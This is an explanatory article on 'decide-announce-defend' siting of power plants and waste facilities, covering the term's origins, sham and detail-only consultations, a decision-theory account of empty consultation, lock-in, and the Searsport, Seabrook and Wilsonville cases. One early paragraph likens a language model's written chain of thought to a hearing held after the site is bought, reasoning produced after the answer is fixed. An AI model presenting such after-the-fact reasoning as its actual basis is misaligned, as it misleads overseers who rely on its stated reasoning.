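# Decide-announce-defend siting and consultation held after the outcome is fixed

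## What is "decide-announce-defend"?

Decide-announce-defend is a way of siting large facilities such as power plants, landfills and waste repositories. A developer or a government settles on a project and a site, announces the choice, and then defends it against objections. "Siting" includes both choosing a facility's location and seeking acceptance and permits for it there. The name dates from American disputes over power plants in the 1970s, and almost everyone who uses it means it as a criticism. Its usual opposite today is consent-based siting, in which communities volunteer and can withdraw before a final commitment.

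The pattern has recently become of interest in AI too, because many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. If a model's internal computation has effectively fixed the answer before it starts writing, the written reasoning resembles a public hearing on a site the developer has already bought.

### The siting problem

Most people agree that a region needs airports, prisons, landfills and power plants, but few want one next door. Laws and Susskind (1991), in *Changing perspectives on the facility siting process*, called such facilities "regionally necessary but locally noxious". The trouble starts because the benefits are spread more widely than the burdens. Shmueli (1979), in *A New Process for Energy Facility Siting*, a master's thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), explained that cheaper or more plentiful energy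 benefits a whole region and sometimes a whole country, while the burdens fall largely on people who live near the plant.

The size of each person's stake also affects who takes part. A new power plant is worth perhaps a few dollars a year to each of the utility's customers, according to the standard account of decide-announce-defend, O'Hare, Bacow and Sanderson's *Facility Siting and Public Opposition* (1983). Customers therefore have much less reason to give up an evening for a hearing than neighbours, who expect more traffic, noise and pollution. Neighbours also tend to know one another and share the simple aim of stopping the project, so they organise easily.

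O'Hare and colleagues found that opponents came from neighbouring towns as often as from the host community, meaning the people and local government where the facility would stand. The host government collects new tax revenue, while neighbouring towns get the traffic but none of the revenue.

Their clearest example of the puzzle is hazardous waste in Massachusetts. In 1979 three communities obtained legislation that kept waste-processing plants out of their towns. Yet when the state surveyed opinion in 1981, only a tiny minority even in those three places opposed all processing of such waste in proper facilities, and only a slightly larger share of state residents wanted it kept out of Massachusetts altogether. The state still had almost no such plants. Similarly, thirteen proposals for refineries in New England failed within about ten years. No single failure explains why the region had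 so little refining capacity, and somebody believed that each one had avoided a serious mistake.

This kind of opposition is usually called NIMBY, for "not in my backyard". Laws and Susskind thought the label unfairly pejorative. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) made a similar complaint in the preface to *Sites for Our Solid Waste* (1990), a guidebook on involving the public. It wrote that talk of a NIMBY syndrome portrays residents as emotional and often ignores the complexity of the conflict. O'Hare and colleagues went further and argued that people on both sides of siting disputes mostly act rationally under the rules they face. They also did not count every defeated project as a loss, because they thought a good siting process should stop unnecessary facilities and reject bad sites as well as get useful facilities built.

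Most earlier writing had treated siting as an engineering exercise, a search for the location with the best mix of fuel supply, transport, safety and other factors. O'Hare and colleagues replied that they knew of no facility that had gone unbuilt because nobody could find the best technical location. Projects failed later, after someone had picked a site and had to get other people to accept it.

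### The three stages

In the first stage, the developer makes a series of technical choices in private with its engineers, market analysts and lawyers, typically without talking to the local government or the people the choices will affect. Most private developers lack eminent domain, the legal power to compel a landowner to sell, so they often keep their plans secret until they hold options on the land (contracts giving them the right to buy it), have the initial environmental reports and have settled on one site as the best.

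The developer then announces the technology and the site to the public as one package. It may mention alternatives, but O'Hare and colleagues observed that these often look contrived, so people see a single firm decision alongside some impossible options. A developer that takes such a strong position at the outset can change little later without appearing to give in.

The defence takes place mainly during permitting and can be very long. Shmueli counted 46 permits or approvals, from 17 federal, state and local jurisdictions, for a single nuclear unit, Boston Edison's Pilgrim plant. They ranged from a town plumbing permit to the federal licence to operate the reactor. The developer has to publish information about the project to apply for permits, and this gives the public its first chance to be heard. Formal environmental review, too, mostly began after the company had chosen its site and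 acquired the land. Shmueli wrote that the public part of the process began when the utility felt it had nearly finished, which cast the public as "spoilers".

Residents have no reason to expect the developer to alter the project or go elsewhere, so they think they can only delay it or stop it. Because the developer seems unwilling to compromise, they refuse to compromise as well. They demand more studies and challenge each permit, partly because the law gives them these tools. A resident who would have settled for a different access road has no obvious way to ask for one and get it.

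The developer often feels cheated too. It may have gone to the town's officials early, explained the benefits and won them over, only to face a crowd of new opponents who accuse the officials of colluding with the company.

This is a sketch of a typical process, and O'Hare and colleagues did not claim that every siting effort follows it. They drew it from a range of case histories and illustrated it with three chosen because they ended badly, so the book is better evidence of how the sequence can fail than of how often it does. One of their own comparisons includes a case in which the approach succeeded. A group of utilities began work on a nuclear plant at Wiscasset, Maine, in 1966 and had it running by 1972. A local group pressed for tighter regulation of the plant but did not try to stop it. The nearby town of Searsport and its would-be developers took much the same approach in the 1970s,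 but the political climate had changed, and they failed three times.

### Where the term comes from

O'Hare and colleagues credited the name to Dennis Ducsik, citing his unpublished doctoral dissertation in civil engineering at MIT, "Electricity Planning and the Environment" (January 1978). Its subtitle referred to a new role for government in making such decisions. The footnote shows that Ducsik was the earliest user they knew of, but it doesn't prove that he coined the phrase. In his introduction to *Public Involvement In Energy Facility Planning* (1987), Ducsik put the phrase in quotation marks, used it for the traditional approach to electricity decisions, and claimed no credit for it.

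The complaint predated the dissertation. Ducsik recalled that in 1975 the law professor Mason Willrich had told utility executives, in their own trade magazine, that a take-it-or-leave-it attitude was earning them needless bad will. Reformers favored "open planning", in which a utility talks to the public while it is still making up its mind. In 1978 the Carter administration proposed a nuclear licensing bill that would have had federal regulators encourage or require it. Most utility managers were wary, and those Ducsik interviewed in the mid-1970s widely expected public involvement in siting to turn into a "can of worms". Even so, in his book he counted at least 34 North American utilities that had tried some non-adversarial form of public involvement while planning a power plant.

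By 1981 the three verbs had appeared in a report by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress. *The Federal Government Should Encourage Early Public, Regulatory, and Industry Cooperation* described the traditional process as one in which industry decides on a site, announces its commitment and defends it before the regulatory agencies. The report, published two years before the book by O'Hare and colleagues, recommended consulting regulators and the public early, while plans are still flexible. GAO used "defend" in a fairly narrow, almost legal sense, to mean that the company argues its case before officials. Later writers use the word for the whole struggle with an angry public.

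How old the practice is depends on whether one means choosing a site privately or having to defend it publicly. Good Energy Collective, a policy group that writes about nuclear power, says the industry adopted decide-announce-defend after the National Environmental Policy Act of 1969, which required developers and the government to identify the environmental impacts of major projects in a record open to public review. GAO and Ducsik both called the method traditional, which suggests something older. Both accounts can be right, because a utility that picked its site privately in 1950 had far fewer people to defend it to. Early regulation dealt mainly with land purchases and electricity rates, and by Shmueli's account regulators added safety, environmental and need-for-power tests between the late 1950s and the early 1970s.

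The phrase then passed into official advice, nearly always as a warning. EPA's *Decision Maker's Guide to Solid Waste Management* (1995) told local officials that behind-the-scenes decision making of this kind was "likely to be unacceptable today", and that the public needed a chance to take part in every phase, from defining the waste problem to running the site. This is a judgement about what citizens will accept, and it leaves open whether sites chosen behind the scenes are technically worse.

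British guidance also criticises decide-announce-defend for the quality of its decisions. In *Mainstreaming collaboration with communities and stakeholders for FCERM* (flood and coastal erosion risk management), Colbourne (2009) studied how the Environment Agency, which is responsible for flood defence in England and Wales, deals with the people it protects. Colbourne concluded that outside perspectives led to better-informed decisions than the agency would reach alone, and contrasted decide-announce-defend with "engage-deliberate-decide", in which the agency first finds the interested parties and works out the problem with them before anybody proposes a solution. The newer model takes more time and money at the start. Colbourne also found the older model still well established in public bodies, along with a belief among agency staff that they knew best. The Local Government Association,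 the national body for local councils, similarly warns in its guidance on stakeholder engagement that a council that decides alone may have to spend heavily on engagement later, with people who no longer trust it.

Some sources accept the method in certain cases. Colbourne allowed that deciding first may be appropriate for routine matters with little controversy and few real options, and that consulting people whose input nobody needs can waste their time. Waste360, a waste industry trade publication, has advised landfill owners that the method may still work for acquiring a site, though it often brings mistrust and opposition once the landfill is operating.

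### No consultation, consultation on details, and a closed choice presented as open

People use "decide-announce-defend" loosely, for situations in which the public has rather different grounds for complaint.

An agency can consult many organisations without asking the people affected. This happened at Charminster, a Dorset village whose residents had wanted flood protection for years and had campaigned for a scheme. According to a local newspaper column that Colbourne reprinted, the Environment Agency sent a consultation document to two national heritage and nature bodies, the district and county councils and the county wildlife trust, but did not consult the villagers. When the villagers saw the plan, they united to campaign against it, because they thought it would make flooding worse in some places and put an ugly embankment in a beautiful spot.

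In a consultation on details, by contrast, the developer says it has settled the main question and asks for views on what remains open, such as the design of the plant or the route of the lorries. This is honest and can produce real changes, but it can also miss what people care about. Shmueli noted that opponents of nuclear plants often ended up disputing the cooling system because the procedure allowed them to challenge it, although their basic objection was to nuclear power. Companies then took major steps to improve the cooling, but the opponents were no more satisfied.

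Finally, the developer may present the main choice as open when it is closed. At Searsport in 1974, Central Maine Power issued inconsistent news releases that left the public unsure whether Sears Island was its preferred site for a nuclear plant or just one of five candidates. Meanwhile, the company was taking options on land, upgrading roads and putting up a weather tower on the island. It denied having a preference until public embarrassment forced it to admit one, and many residents felt deceived. EPA advised in 1995 that token participation brings no credibility and may offend people more than no consultation at all.

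A consultation is empty when no response could change the decision. A consultation on details is therefore empty as far as the site is concerned, and so is a sham consultation about the site itself. The two differ in what the developer has told people about the questions it is asking. O'Hare and colleagues argued, against planners who hope to overcome opposition with more public meetings, that presenting one's views is not the same as being able to alter the outcome.

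It can be hard for attendees to tell which kind of meeting they are in, because the microphones and comment forms are the same and the developer's real commitments are in contracts they have not seen. A single project can also pass through all of these situations. The company may say nothing while it secures land, present a list of doubtful alternatives at the announcement, and discuss pipes and roads during permitting. Central Maine Power eventually became more forthcoming. It sent a representative to Searsport every week that autumn and opened an information office there in January 1975, but by then most people had already taken a side.

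## Why do organisations consult after they have decided, and when is that consultation empty?

Central Maine Power lost a good deal of trust at Searsport through secrecy, but a developer can have sound reasons to settle on a site before telling anyone.

### The case for deciding first

If a utility announces that it is considering three farms for a power station, each owner learns that the company needs a large plot and has few alternatives, and can hold out for a much higher price. O'Hare and colleagues pointed out that a developer without the power to compel a sale would have to secretly secure options to buy several sites before it could safely discuss any of them in public. Offering the public a real choice of sites therefore costs the developer much more than proposing a single site.

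Developers also have reason to avoid publishing a shortlist, because naming several sites stirs up opposition in several places at once. Some governments first agreed on criteria and then searched openly for land that met them, with discouraging results. In the Delaware River Basin, widely accepted criteria for a chemical landfill left only a narrow strip of suitable soil, roughly along the New Jersey Turnpike. People living there promptly proposed new criteria that would exclude it. In Connecticut, the criteria ruled out the whole western part of the state, and the more rural east united against the process. When a Massachusetts report named three locations as well suited to hazardous waste disposal, the legislature immediately barred their use.

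Companies also choose a site early because detailed studies are expensive, so one that wants to save money studies only the site that looks best. A utility planning a nuclear plant also had to commit to a technology and invest heavily in a preferred site by the time it applied for a licence, partly to meet forecast demand and partly to get in line for equipment. It needed data from that site to write a satisfactory environmental report. Residents can say little about noise or traffic until they know where the plant would go.

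American permit law, as O'Hare and colleagues described it in 1983, reinforced the habit of deciding before consulting. Regulators ruled on applications, so a developer had to finish a proposal before regulators could hold a hearing on it. Congress had required hearings for nuclear plants in 1957, expecting open discussion of the hazards to make the plants safe and persuade the public that they were. Most people saw the hearings as public education. The arrangement seemed to work until about 1968, when participants began to raise social and environmental objections that the licensing process had not considered. Shmueli added that an agency held its formal public hearing only after it had tentatively decided to approve the project.

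A company could therefore arrive at a hearing with its mind made up without having broken a rule or lied. But while the fear of landowners justifies hiding addresses, it doesn't justify silence about whether the region needs a plant or which technology to use. A company could discuss both before it looked at any farms.

### Four fallacies about opposition

Developers would be less tempted to decide first if they expected a long fight afterwards. O'Hare and colleagues thought that many developers didn't expect one because they misunderstood why people object and what would satisfy them. The researchers named four such "fallacies" after professions, but admitted that these were caricatures and that plenty of engineers, for example, commit the lawyer's fallacy.

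Pickets, nervous lenders or a hostile legislature can stop a project that has every permit. The lawyer's fallacy is to overlook this and treat siting as a series of legal tests. A developer who makes this mistake expects to build once it has written a thorough impact statement, hired excellent counsel, won its permits and had any injunctions lifted.

Two engineers who disagree can often settle the matter with a few hours at a computer and a blackboard. The engineer's fallacy is to expect that a complete and objective study of the best site will likewise persuade everyone in a town. A good project benefits a whole company, but an investment that is good for most people in a region may be bad for a few. Those few can reject the study even if they cannot find a mistake in it.

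Many opponents treat offers of money as bribes, and some fight harder to prove that their objections were sincere. The belief that enough money will settle any objection is called the economist's fallacy. O'Hare and colleagues objected only to this belief and favoured negotiated compensation themselves. The form of the payment can matter as much as the amount. Opponents of the Grayrocks dam, which threatened whooping crane habitat, refused a cash settlement but accepted it when the developer offered it again as a trust fund for the bird.

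The planner's fallacy bears most directly on consultation. A planner who believes that opposition comes from different values and experiences will want to bring everyone together so that the groups and officials can hear one another. But the groups may understand one another well and still want incompatible things. Full disclosure often confirms what tentative opponents suspected, and sometimes shows them that the project will be worse for them than they had feared. A hearing can achieve everything the planner hoped for, with every view heard, without changing the choice of site.

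### A formal definition of emptiness

Decision theory makes exact the difference between stating a view and being able to alter the outcome. It values information by how much it improves a choice. Liang's *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) gives the standard measure, which for a choice among a few sites is:

V = E( maxₐ E(u(a, θ) | s) ) − maxₐ E(u(a, θ))

Here V is the value of the consultation, and a is an option, such as building at site A or site B. The symbol θ (theta) stands for the unknown facts, such as whether a plant at A would pollute a well. The consultation's answer is s, and the vertical bar means "given". The decision-maker's payoff from option a is u(a, θ) if the facts are θ. E is the expected value, an average weighted by probability, and maxₐ means taking the option that makes the expression after it largest.

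The term before the minus sign is what the developer can expect if it waits for the answer and then picks the best option. The term after it is the best the developer can expect if it chooses now. If the same option is best whatever the answer, the two terms are equal, so V is zero and the consultation is empty.

An empty consultation can still teach the developer something, as an exercise in Liang's text shows. Suppose two sites are equally likely to be the better one, and a survey identifies the better site three times out of four. The developer commissions a second, independent survey of the same quality. If the surveys agree, the developer builds on the site they both picked, with more confidence. If they disagree, the two sites are again equally likely to be better, and the developer may as well follow the first survey. The second survey always changes the developer's beliefs, but the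 developer's chance of choosing the better site remains three in four.

Commitment can produce the same result. Suppose site A is better than site B by 10 units, say millions of dollars, and there is a 0.3 chance that public comments will reveal a harm of 15 at A. If they do, the developer gains 5 by switching to B. Consultation is therefore worth 0.3 × 5 = 1.5 to a developer that has not yet committed. The formula gives the same figure. If B counts as zero, choosing A without consulting yields 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 5 = 5.5 on average, while consulting first yields 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7, which is 1.5 more.

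Now suppose the developer has already spent 8 on roads and foundations at A, and would have to spend another 8 at B. A's lead grows from 10 to 18, so A is still ahead by 3 even if the comments reveal the harm.

| | Before commitment | After spending 8 at A |
|---|---|---|
| A's lead if comments reveal no harm (probability 0.7) | 10 | 18 |
| A's lead if comments reveal the harm (probability 0.3) | −5 | 3 |
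| Best choice | A, or B if the harm appears | A in either case |
| Value of the consultation | 1.5 | 0 |

The consultation loses its value gradually. It is worth 0.9 after 2 has been put into site A, 0.3 after 4, and nothing from 5 onwards. It can become worthless without any announcement or vote.

The developer in this example ignores what it has already spent and compares only what each site would cost from now on, so it is not committing the sunk cost fallacy. On those figures, staying at A is correct. The developer may also be sincere. It can read every comment, believe everything it is told about the harm, and be ready to move if the case is strong enough. The consultation is still empty, because no response it could receive would be strong enough. A cynical developer that has spent nothing, by contrast, might move if it learned of a problem that would cost it money.

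Whether the consultation is empty depends largely on whose payoffs u includes. If the harm of 15 falls entirely on the neighbours, and the developer neither pays for it nor cares about it, A leads by 10 whatever the neighbours write. The consultation is then empty from the first day, before any money has been paid. Liability rules or compensation can make it worth something by making the developer pay for part of the harm.

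Whether a consultation is empty also depends on which answers are possible and which options are available. A harm of 20 would overturn A's lead of 18, so a developer that underestimates what residents might know can wrongly think its consultation empty. A consultation on details can also be valuable after the site is fixed. Suppose that spending 6 on a different drainage system would remove the harm at A. The developer can then use the comments to decide whether to install the drains, which is worth 0.3 × (15 − 6) = 2.7.

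Organisations may commit before consulting because asking can itself change the situation, for example by alerting landowners. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) reviews I. J. Good's 1967 proof that a coherent decision-maker always prefers to collect free evidence rather than ignore it, but consultation is seldom free. Its benefit is what the OECD's account of cost-benefit analysis calls "quasi-option value", the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. In the example that value is 1.5, so if publicity would add 3 to the price of the land, the developer does better by committing first and asking later. However, the extra 3 would only pass from the developer to a farmer, while the harm is a real loss to somebody, so secrecy that is right for the company can be wrong for the region.

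### Formal decisions, lock-in and narrowed lists

A formal decision is easy to date because it is usually a vote, a permit or a signed order, but it may come long after the matter is settled. *Lock-in and Its Influence on the Project Performance of Large-Scale Transportation Infrastructure* (Cantarelli, Flyvbjerg and colleagues, 2010) distinguishes the formal decision to build from the "real" one in two Dutch railway projects: the Betuweroute, a freight line linking the port of Rotterdam with its European hinterland, and HSL-South, the Dutch part of a high-speed route between Amsterdam, Brussels and Paris. The formal decision on both came in 1996, but the paper puts the point of no return in 1992, when the government opened a national planning procedure for each line.

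That procedure was officially a new opportunity to question the Betuweroute fundamentally. An official inquiry later found that opening the procedure made the project harder to reverse, "which was exactly as the Cabinet had intended". The date used as the baseline also changes the size of the cost overrun. The Betuweroute went 12.7 per cent over the 1996 estimate, but 64.6 per cent over the 1992 estimate.

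"No return" here is a judgement about politics, made afterwards from documents. Parliament had not yet formally decided, and some things were still open. For example, public pressure got Antwerp added as a stop on the high-speed route. Still, the study makes a good case that the date of the vote is a poor guide to when objections stopped mattering.

Lock-in, by contrast, occurs when an organisation has already committed money, contracts or reputation to one option and would lose too much by switching. The 8 spent at site A is an example. Cantarelli and colleagues used the word more narrowly, for over-commitment to an inefficient project, which makes lock-in bad by definition. They allowed that early commitment can be useful when it prevents delay. They also gave more weight to psychology than the site A example does. People often carry on with a failing project because stopping would turn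 a possible loss into a certain one, and politicians who have defended a railway in public fear losing credibility if they change their minds.

An outcome can also become fixed because nobody seriously considers anything else, even if no one has yet spent much. Dutch planners took a new freight railway as their starting point and never fully examined whether barges could carry the goods. On the HSL-South high-speed line, the cabinet held rigidly to a design speed of 300 kilometres per hour. Other options appeared in the consultation round but had no fair chance of success.

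The US National Environmental Policy Act required agencies to describe alternatives to a proposed project. O'Hare and colleagues observed that developers had an incentive to save their real second choices for later projects and to put forward "dogs", sites whose only value was to make the preferred one look good. This met the legal requirement and reduced the risk that an official would recommend a different site.

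In the formula, narrowing the list removes options from a, while lock-in changes the payoffs u. A formal decision may do neither if the body that made it can easily reverse it. Consultation can therefore be genuine even after a vote, and it can be empty years before one if the list has already been narrowed or an option locked in.

Shmueli described lock-in and the narrowing of options together in 1979. Environmental law provided for the consideration of alternative sites, but the Seabrook nuclear plant in New Hampshire showed that this came too late to be meaningful. By then, the investment in the original site and the momentum behind it ensured that no other site would get real consideration. Dividing the work among regulators made matters worse. Many agencies each examined the same proposal from a narrow angle, and none was responsible for comparing a broad range of alternatives, so even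 careful reviews could still leave open whether the plant belonged somewhere else.

O'Hare and Bacow advised Shmueli on the thesis, which drew on case studies from the same research project as their book, so the agreement between the two works is weaker evidence than it looks. Alternatives also arrived too late in the Dutch railway cases, which are a better check because they involved different law, a different kind of project and different researchers.

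### Why opponents harden their position

Residents who can only delay or stop a project have good reasons to refuse a compromise. Shmueli wrote that concerned citizens could directly influence the decision only by becoming a party to a trial-like hearing and trying to stop the project.

Delay is the only threat opponents can make that really hurts a developer. Shmueli put the cost of each month's delay to a nuclear plant in the millions of dollars. A regulated utility often could not charge customers for construction until the plant was running, so a longer delay meant more borrowing and more interest. The litigants' own costs were far smaller, and some of them gained from the delay. O'Hare and colleagues noted that opponents sometimes dropped a lawsuit in return for stricter environmental protection than the law required. An opponent who offers to compromise before the developer has shown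 any willingness to do so gives up this leverage for nothing.

Residents also have little reason to study the developer's evidence. A parent who believes a refinery is unstoppable gains nothing by reading a report on how it will affect the schools, since no finding would change what happens. A committed opponent would need overwhelming evidence to prefer the plant to the status quo, which an impact statement of a few hundred pages is unlikely to provide. The information is therefore worth almost nothing to either of them, just as a hearing is worth nothing to a developer who cannot change the plan. Developers tend to see residents' lack of interest as ignorance or stubbornness.

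The developer's position hardens too, because it has followed the rules and invested heavily, only to find that this was not enough. It might offer opponents a settlement, but it cannot be sure that this will end the opposition, because an organisation cannot bind all of its members. The Massachusetts Wildlife Federation, for example, agreed to drop its opposition to a second nuclear unit at Pilgrim in return for a wildlife monitoring programme paid for by the developer. Two of its subgroups threatened to leave, one because it thought the opposition had been unwarranted and the other because it found the settlement unacceptable.

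Even when both sides act rationally, they can hurt people who are not involved. Long litigation over a hydroelectric project at Storm King Mountain, on the Hudson River, delayed the retirement of old oil-burning plants around New York City. In Shmueli's view, the delay preserved the river's scenery but partly sacrificed Manhattan's air quality.

O'Hare and colleagues thought it would help to keep more of the project adjustable. If the design or the compensation can still change, modest evidence may be enough to move a resident to a nearby position, which makes the evidence worth reading. They also had hopes for federal rules, issued in the late 1970s, that made agencies invite likely opponents to help decide what an impact statement should cover before anyone wrote it. Asking for an extra study at that stage delays the project very little, and an opponent who waits and then sues has to show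 that the request could not have come earlier. However, the rules dealt with what the agencies would study, and a developer could still come to that first meeting already holding an option on the land.

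## What happened to power, waste and carbon storage projects settled in advance?

### Searsport, Maine

Central Maine Power chose Sears Island, in Penobscot Bay, as the site for its second nuclear plant. The island was uninhabited and had a single owner, the Bangor and Aroostook Railroad, so the company would not have to bargain with several landowners. The island also had good access and industrial surroundings, and officials in the town of Searsport were eager for industry. According to O'Hare and colleagues, the company did not discuss its plans with those officials until it had studied the island enough to choose it. It volunteered nothing to state officials, so they could not answer citizens' questions.

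Searsport needed little persuading. It earned much less from tourists and summer residents than Wiscasset did, and its unemployment rate in 1977 was 21 per cent. Wiscasset's nuclear plant had raised that town's property tax revenue almost sevenfold, even though the tax rate had fallen. Searsport had already lost one project for the island, an oil refinery that the developer brought there after Portland's city council opposed it. That plan collapsed by 1973 because it could not meet state environmental standards and because coastal residents and out-of-state property owners lobbied against any refinery in Maine.

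In midsummer 1974 Searsport changed the island's zoning to suit the nuclear plant, and two weeks later the company began work on its weather tower. The public learned of the 1,200-megawatt project that August, amid contradictory news releases and denials that badly damaged trust in the company.

Formally, almost everything about the project could still change. The company had no federal licence, and the project ended before anyone wrote an environmental impact statement for it. The opposition group, which drew its support from surrounding towns, raised questions about safety, cost and other sources of energy, but a geological problem stopped the project.

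Federal rules restricted building near a "capable" fault, one that could cause earthquakes. Sears Island had faults left by the slow rise of the land after the glaciers melted. The company asked the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, to change the definition so that such faults would not count. NRC staff said unofficially that they would not. Citizens for Safe Power for Maine sent in the only negative comment. After two more years without a ruling, the company cancelled the plant. Shortly afterwards the NRC refused the change, though it agreed to look at such faults case by case.

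O'Hare and colleagues inferred from the NRC's slowness that public controversy had influenced the agency, but a regulator might take two years over an earthquake rule for other reasons.

By then Central Maine Power had invested eight million dollars in the site. It hoped to recover about half of this by building a coal plant there instead, so the investment gave it more reason to keep the island than to keep pursuing nuclear power. In 1977 it applied to build a 600-megawatt plant. The state's Public Utilities Commission rejected the application in October 1979 because Maine would not need the electricity. The company could have discussed the need for more electricity with the public years earlier, without naming a site.

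### Seabrook, New Hampshire

Public Service Company of New Hampshire was more open about its site. In 1969 the town of Seabrook, five miles north of the Massachusetts border, approved the sale of its old landfill to the company for a nuclear power station. Marshland bordered the site on three sides. Most residents initially liked the idea. They expected jobs, a large taxpayer that produced no smoke, and some benefit to the local clams from the warm cooling water.

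The company had chosen the site for its cheap land, water, skilled labour, transport and closeness to customers, and had planned and financed two reactors on that basis. Then, in the early 1970s, new environmental laws limited pollution and let citizens enforce the limits. The company did not reconsider, and O'Hare and colleagues gave three reasons. Its managers could not see why reasonable people would object to a clean modern plant, when environmental groups had just been protesting against smelly oil refineries. They thought any change to the cheapest design would cause expensive delay. They also found it hard to accept that environmentalists now had legal power over the project. As opposition grew, the company's only aim became to get "the damn thing built".

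The company began applying for permits in 1973, four years after the town had approved the land sale. The main issue still undecided was the cooling system. The original design drew in cold seawater through an open channel, passed it through the plant once and returned it to the sea warmer. When opponents argued that this would harm the marsh and harbour, the company agreed to drill tunnels under the rock and release the water more than a mile offshore. EPA tentatively approved once-through cooling in 1975, withdrew the approval in November 1976, and restored it in 1977 after the company appealed to the head of the agency. A court then ordered him to reconsider, and he approved the system again in August 1978. Construction had started in 1976 and stopped several times.

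The site itself was also open in principle, since the law required the NRC to examine alternatives. According to *Seacoast Anti-pollution League v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1979), a ruling by the federal appeals court in Boston, the NRC and its licensing boards identified about 28 possible alternatives, but another site had to be "obviously superior" to displace Seabrook. When the NRC compared costs, it counted what it would take to complete Seabrook and left out the money already spent there.

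The same court had already held that neither rule was illegal in itself. But the NRC sometimes let the company build before licensing was complete. Seabrook's cost advantage therefore grew during the inquiry, much as site A's did once its developer had started spending money there.

Opponents wanted the NRC to consider southern New England, which lay outside the company's territory but would receive some of the power. They first suggested this after the deadline for comments on the draft environmental statement, but the NRC agreed in 1977 to look at sites in the region that already had reactors or where utilities had postponed them. An appeal board thought three of these, Millstone, Pilgrim and Montague, were the strongest candidates, but it found too little evidence to say whether any was obviously superior.

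In June 1978 the NRC voted two to one to stop looking for alternative sites. It reasoned that eighteen others had already failed the test, so one of these three was unlikely to pass. Opponents replied that the original alternatives had been "straw men" that nobody had examined rigorously. O'Hare and colleagues made much the same complaint about developers' "dogs". The court upheld the NRC's decision and declined to consider the opponents' argument because they should have raised it in a case the year before. Bradford, the dissenting commissioner, thought the affair showed the danger of building before an impartial environmental survey is complete. Another commissioner, Kennedy, mainly blamed government bureaucracy.

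Outside the hearings, people who had lost faith in lawsuits formed the Clamshell Alliance in 1976 and turned to civil disobedience. On one occasion 1,400 demonstrators occupied the site. The town had changed its mind too. Construction blocked traffic and access to the harbour, and when Seabrook tried to restrict the plant's water use during a severe shortage, the company went to court to stop it. Residents rejected the plant in non-binding votes in 1976 and 1977. Even so, most people seem to have put up with it because the town's tax rate had halved.

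O'Hare and colleagues wrote in 1983 that the opponents had lost their last legal fight in 1978 but might still win because the company was running out of money. But the litigation went on much longer. In May 1979 the First Circuit rejected another challenge to EPA's approval of the cooling system, according to the *Environmental Law Reporter*'s summary, *Seacoast Anti-Pollution League v. Costle* (1979). Massachusetts later refused to submit evacuation plans for its towns near the plant, which held up the operating licence.

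Public Service filed for bankruptcy in January 1988. By then the owners had abandoned one reactor and finished the other, but could not yet run it commercially. The NRC granted a full-power licence in March 1990, and the plant began commercial operation that August, 21 years after the town had approved the land sale. Wiscasset's plant had taken six years. Massachusetts and local opponents were still arguing against the NRC in court in September 1990, in the case the D.C. Circuit decided as *Commonwealth of Massachusetts v. United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1991).

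The opponents were not solely responsible for the bankruptcy. The company's financial troubles had begun in 1971, before any active opposition, and demand for electricity grew more slowly than the company had expected, though delay made both problems worse.

### Wilsonville, Illinois

The fight at Wilsonville began after the facility had opened. A former official of the Illinois Environmental Protection Agency set up a company called Earthline in 1974 and looked for a site to dispose of hazardous industrial waste. He found 130 acres on the edge of a coal-mining village, 90 of them inside its limits. The mine below had closed in 1954 and left a large heap of spoil, and villagers had been using the land as an open dump. Earthline applied for a state permit in February 1976 and received permission to operate in September. SCA Services, a larger firm, bought the company in October, and the facility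 opened in November.

The village had no say in this. The Illinois Appellate Court explained in its 1979 ruling on the case that local governments without "home rule" powers could not use zoning or permits to block a landfill the state had licensed. Residents might have petitioned a state board for a public hearing, but they did not know they could, and at the time had no reason to want one.

When Earthline applied for the permit, it wrote to village officials and several residents about a facility that would recover, treat and store "industrial residues" and reclaim the site, and it implied that there would be jobs. It held an open house on opening day. The developers later insisted that they had fully informed the village, but O'Hare and colleagues concluded that residents had not understood that the plant would take hazardous waste. The Illinois Supreme Court's 1981 ruling was harsher.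 It cited evidence that company representatives had told the village board, when the water works commissioner asked directly, that no toxic materials would be buried there. The company buried solid cyanide, asbestos, pesticides, mercury, arsenic and polychlorinated biphenyls (PCBs), toxic compounds used in electrical equipment.

For about four months the village accepted the landfill. Residents complained of smells, a few spills, damage from trucks and fewer jobs than they had hoped for, but they were neutral or slightly in favour of it. In April 1977, they read in the local newspaper that the site would receive soil contaminated with PCBs from a spill in Missouri.

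A state senator held a meeting, and a priest reportedly told parishioners that the landfill was dangerous and should close. By Sunday evening an armed crowd had gathered to stop the trucks. Local leaders persuaded a retired judge to take legal action for the village, provided there was no violence, and the crowd went home. The company cancelled Monday's delivery. The village sued, and the county, the county farm bureau and the state's Attorney General followed.

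SCA first responded by asking the state agency to keep its remaining waste permits confidential. In the absence of information, rumours spread. Some residents confused PCBs with PBBs, different chemicals that had recently poisoned cattle in Michigan. Others heard, falsely, that the site held nerve gas, and the landowner reportedly said that Earthline could store nerve gas if it wished. Midway through the court proceedings, the company offered to settle all damage claims and pave the main street. Village officials reportedly replied that they would accept only permanent closure and the removal of all the waste.

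The company had every permit it needed, but the courts could still find that the landfill was a nuisance. A developer who thought the permits settled the matter would have been committing the lawyer's fallacy. The 104-day trial was largely about whether the ground would hold the waste. The company did not expect the steel drums to last, and relied on the clay around them. Before the site opened, the company's engineer had found that the clay was very nearly watertight. After it opened, another of the company's experts took samples, and the leakiest was almost a hundred times more permeable than the leakiest of the earlier ones.

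The old mine also lay about 300 feet below the landfill. The plaintiffs' main expert on the subject, a mining engineer, found that the ground had cracked and sunk in a wheat field half a mile away. He dug a trench there and poured green dye into a crack ten feet from it. The dye reached the trench within 25 minutes. He testified that similar cracks would open at the landfill and let the waste into the groundwater. The company's experts replied that any sinking would be slight and that engineers could repair it.

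In August 1978 the trial court ordered the company to close the landfill, dig up the waste and restore the land. While the company was asking to stay open during its appeal, the village shut the site at once by digging a trench across the access road, supposedly to repair a culvert. The Illinois Supreme Court upheld the order in May 1981. It gave the state's permits little weight because the state agency had relied on the company's data, which the trial had shown to be inaccurate.

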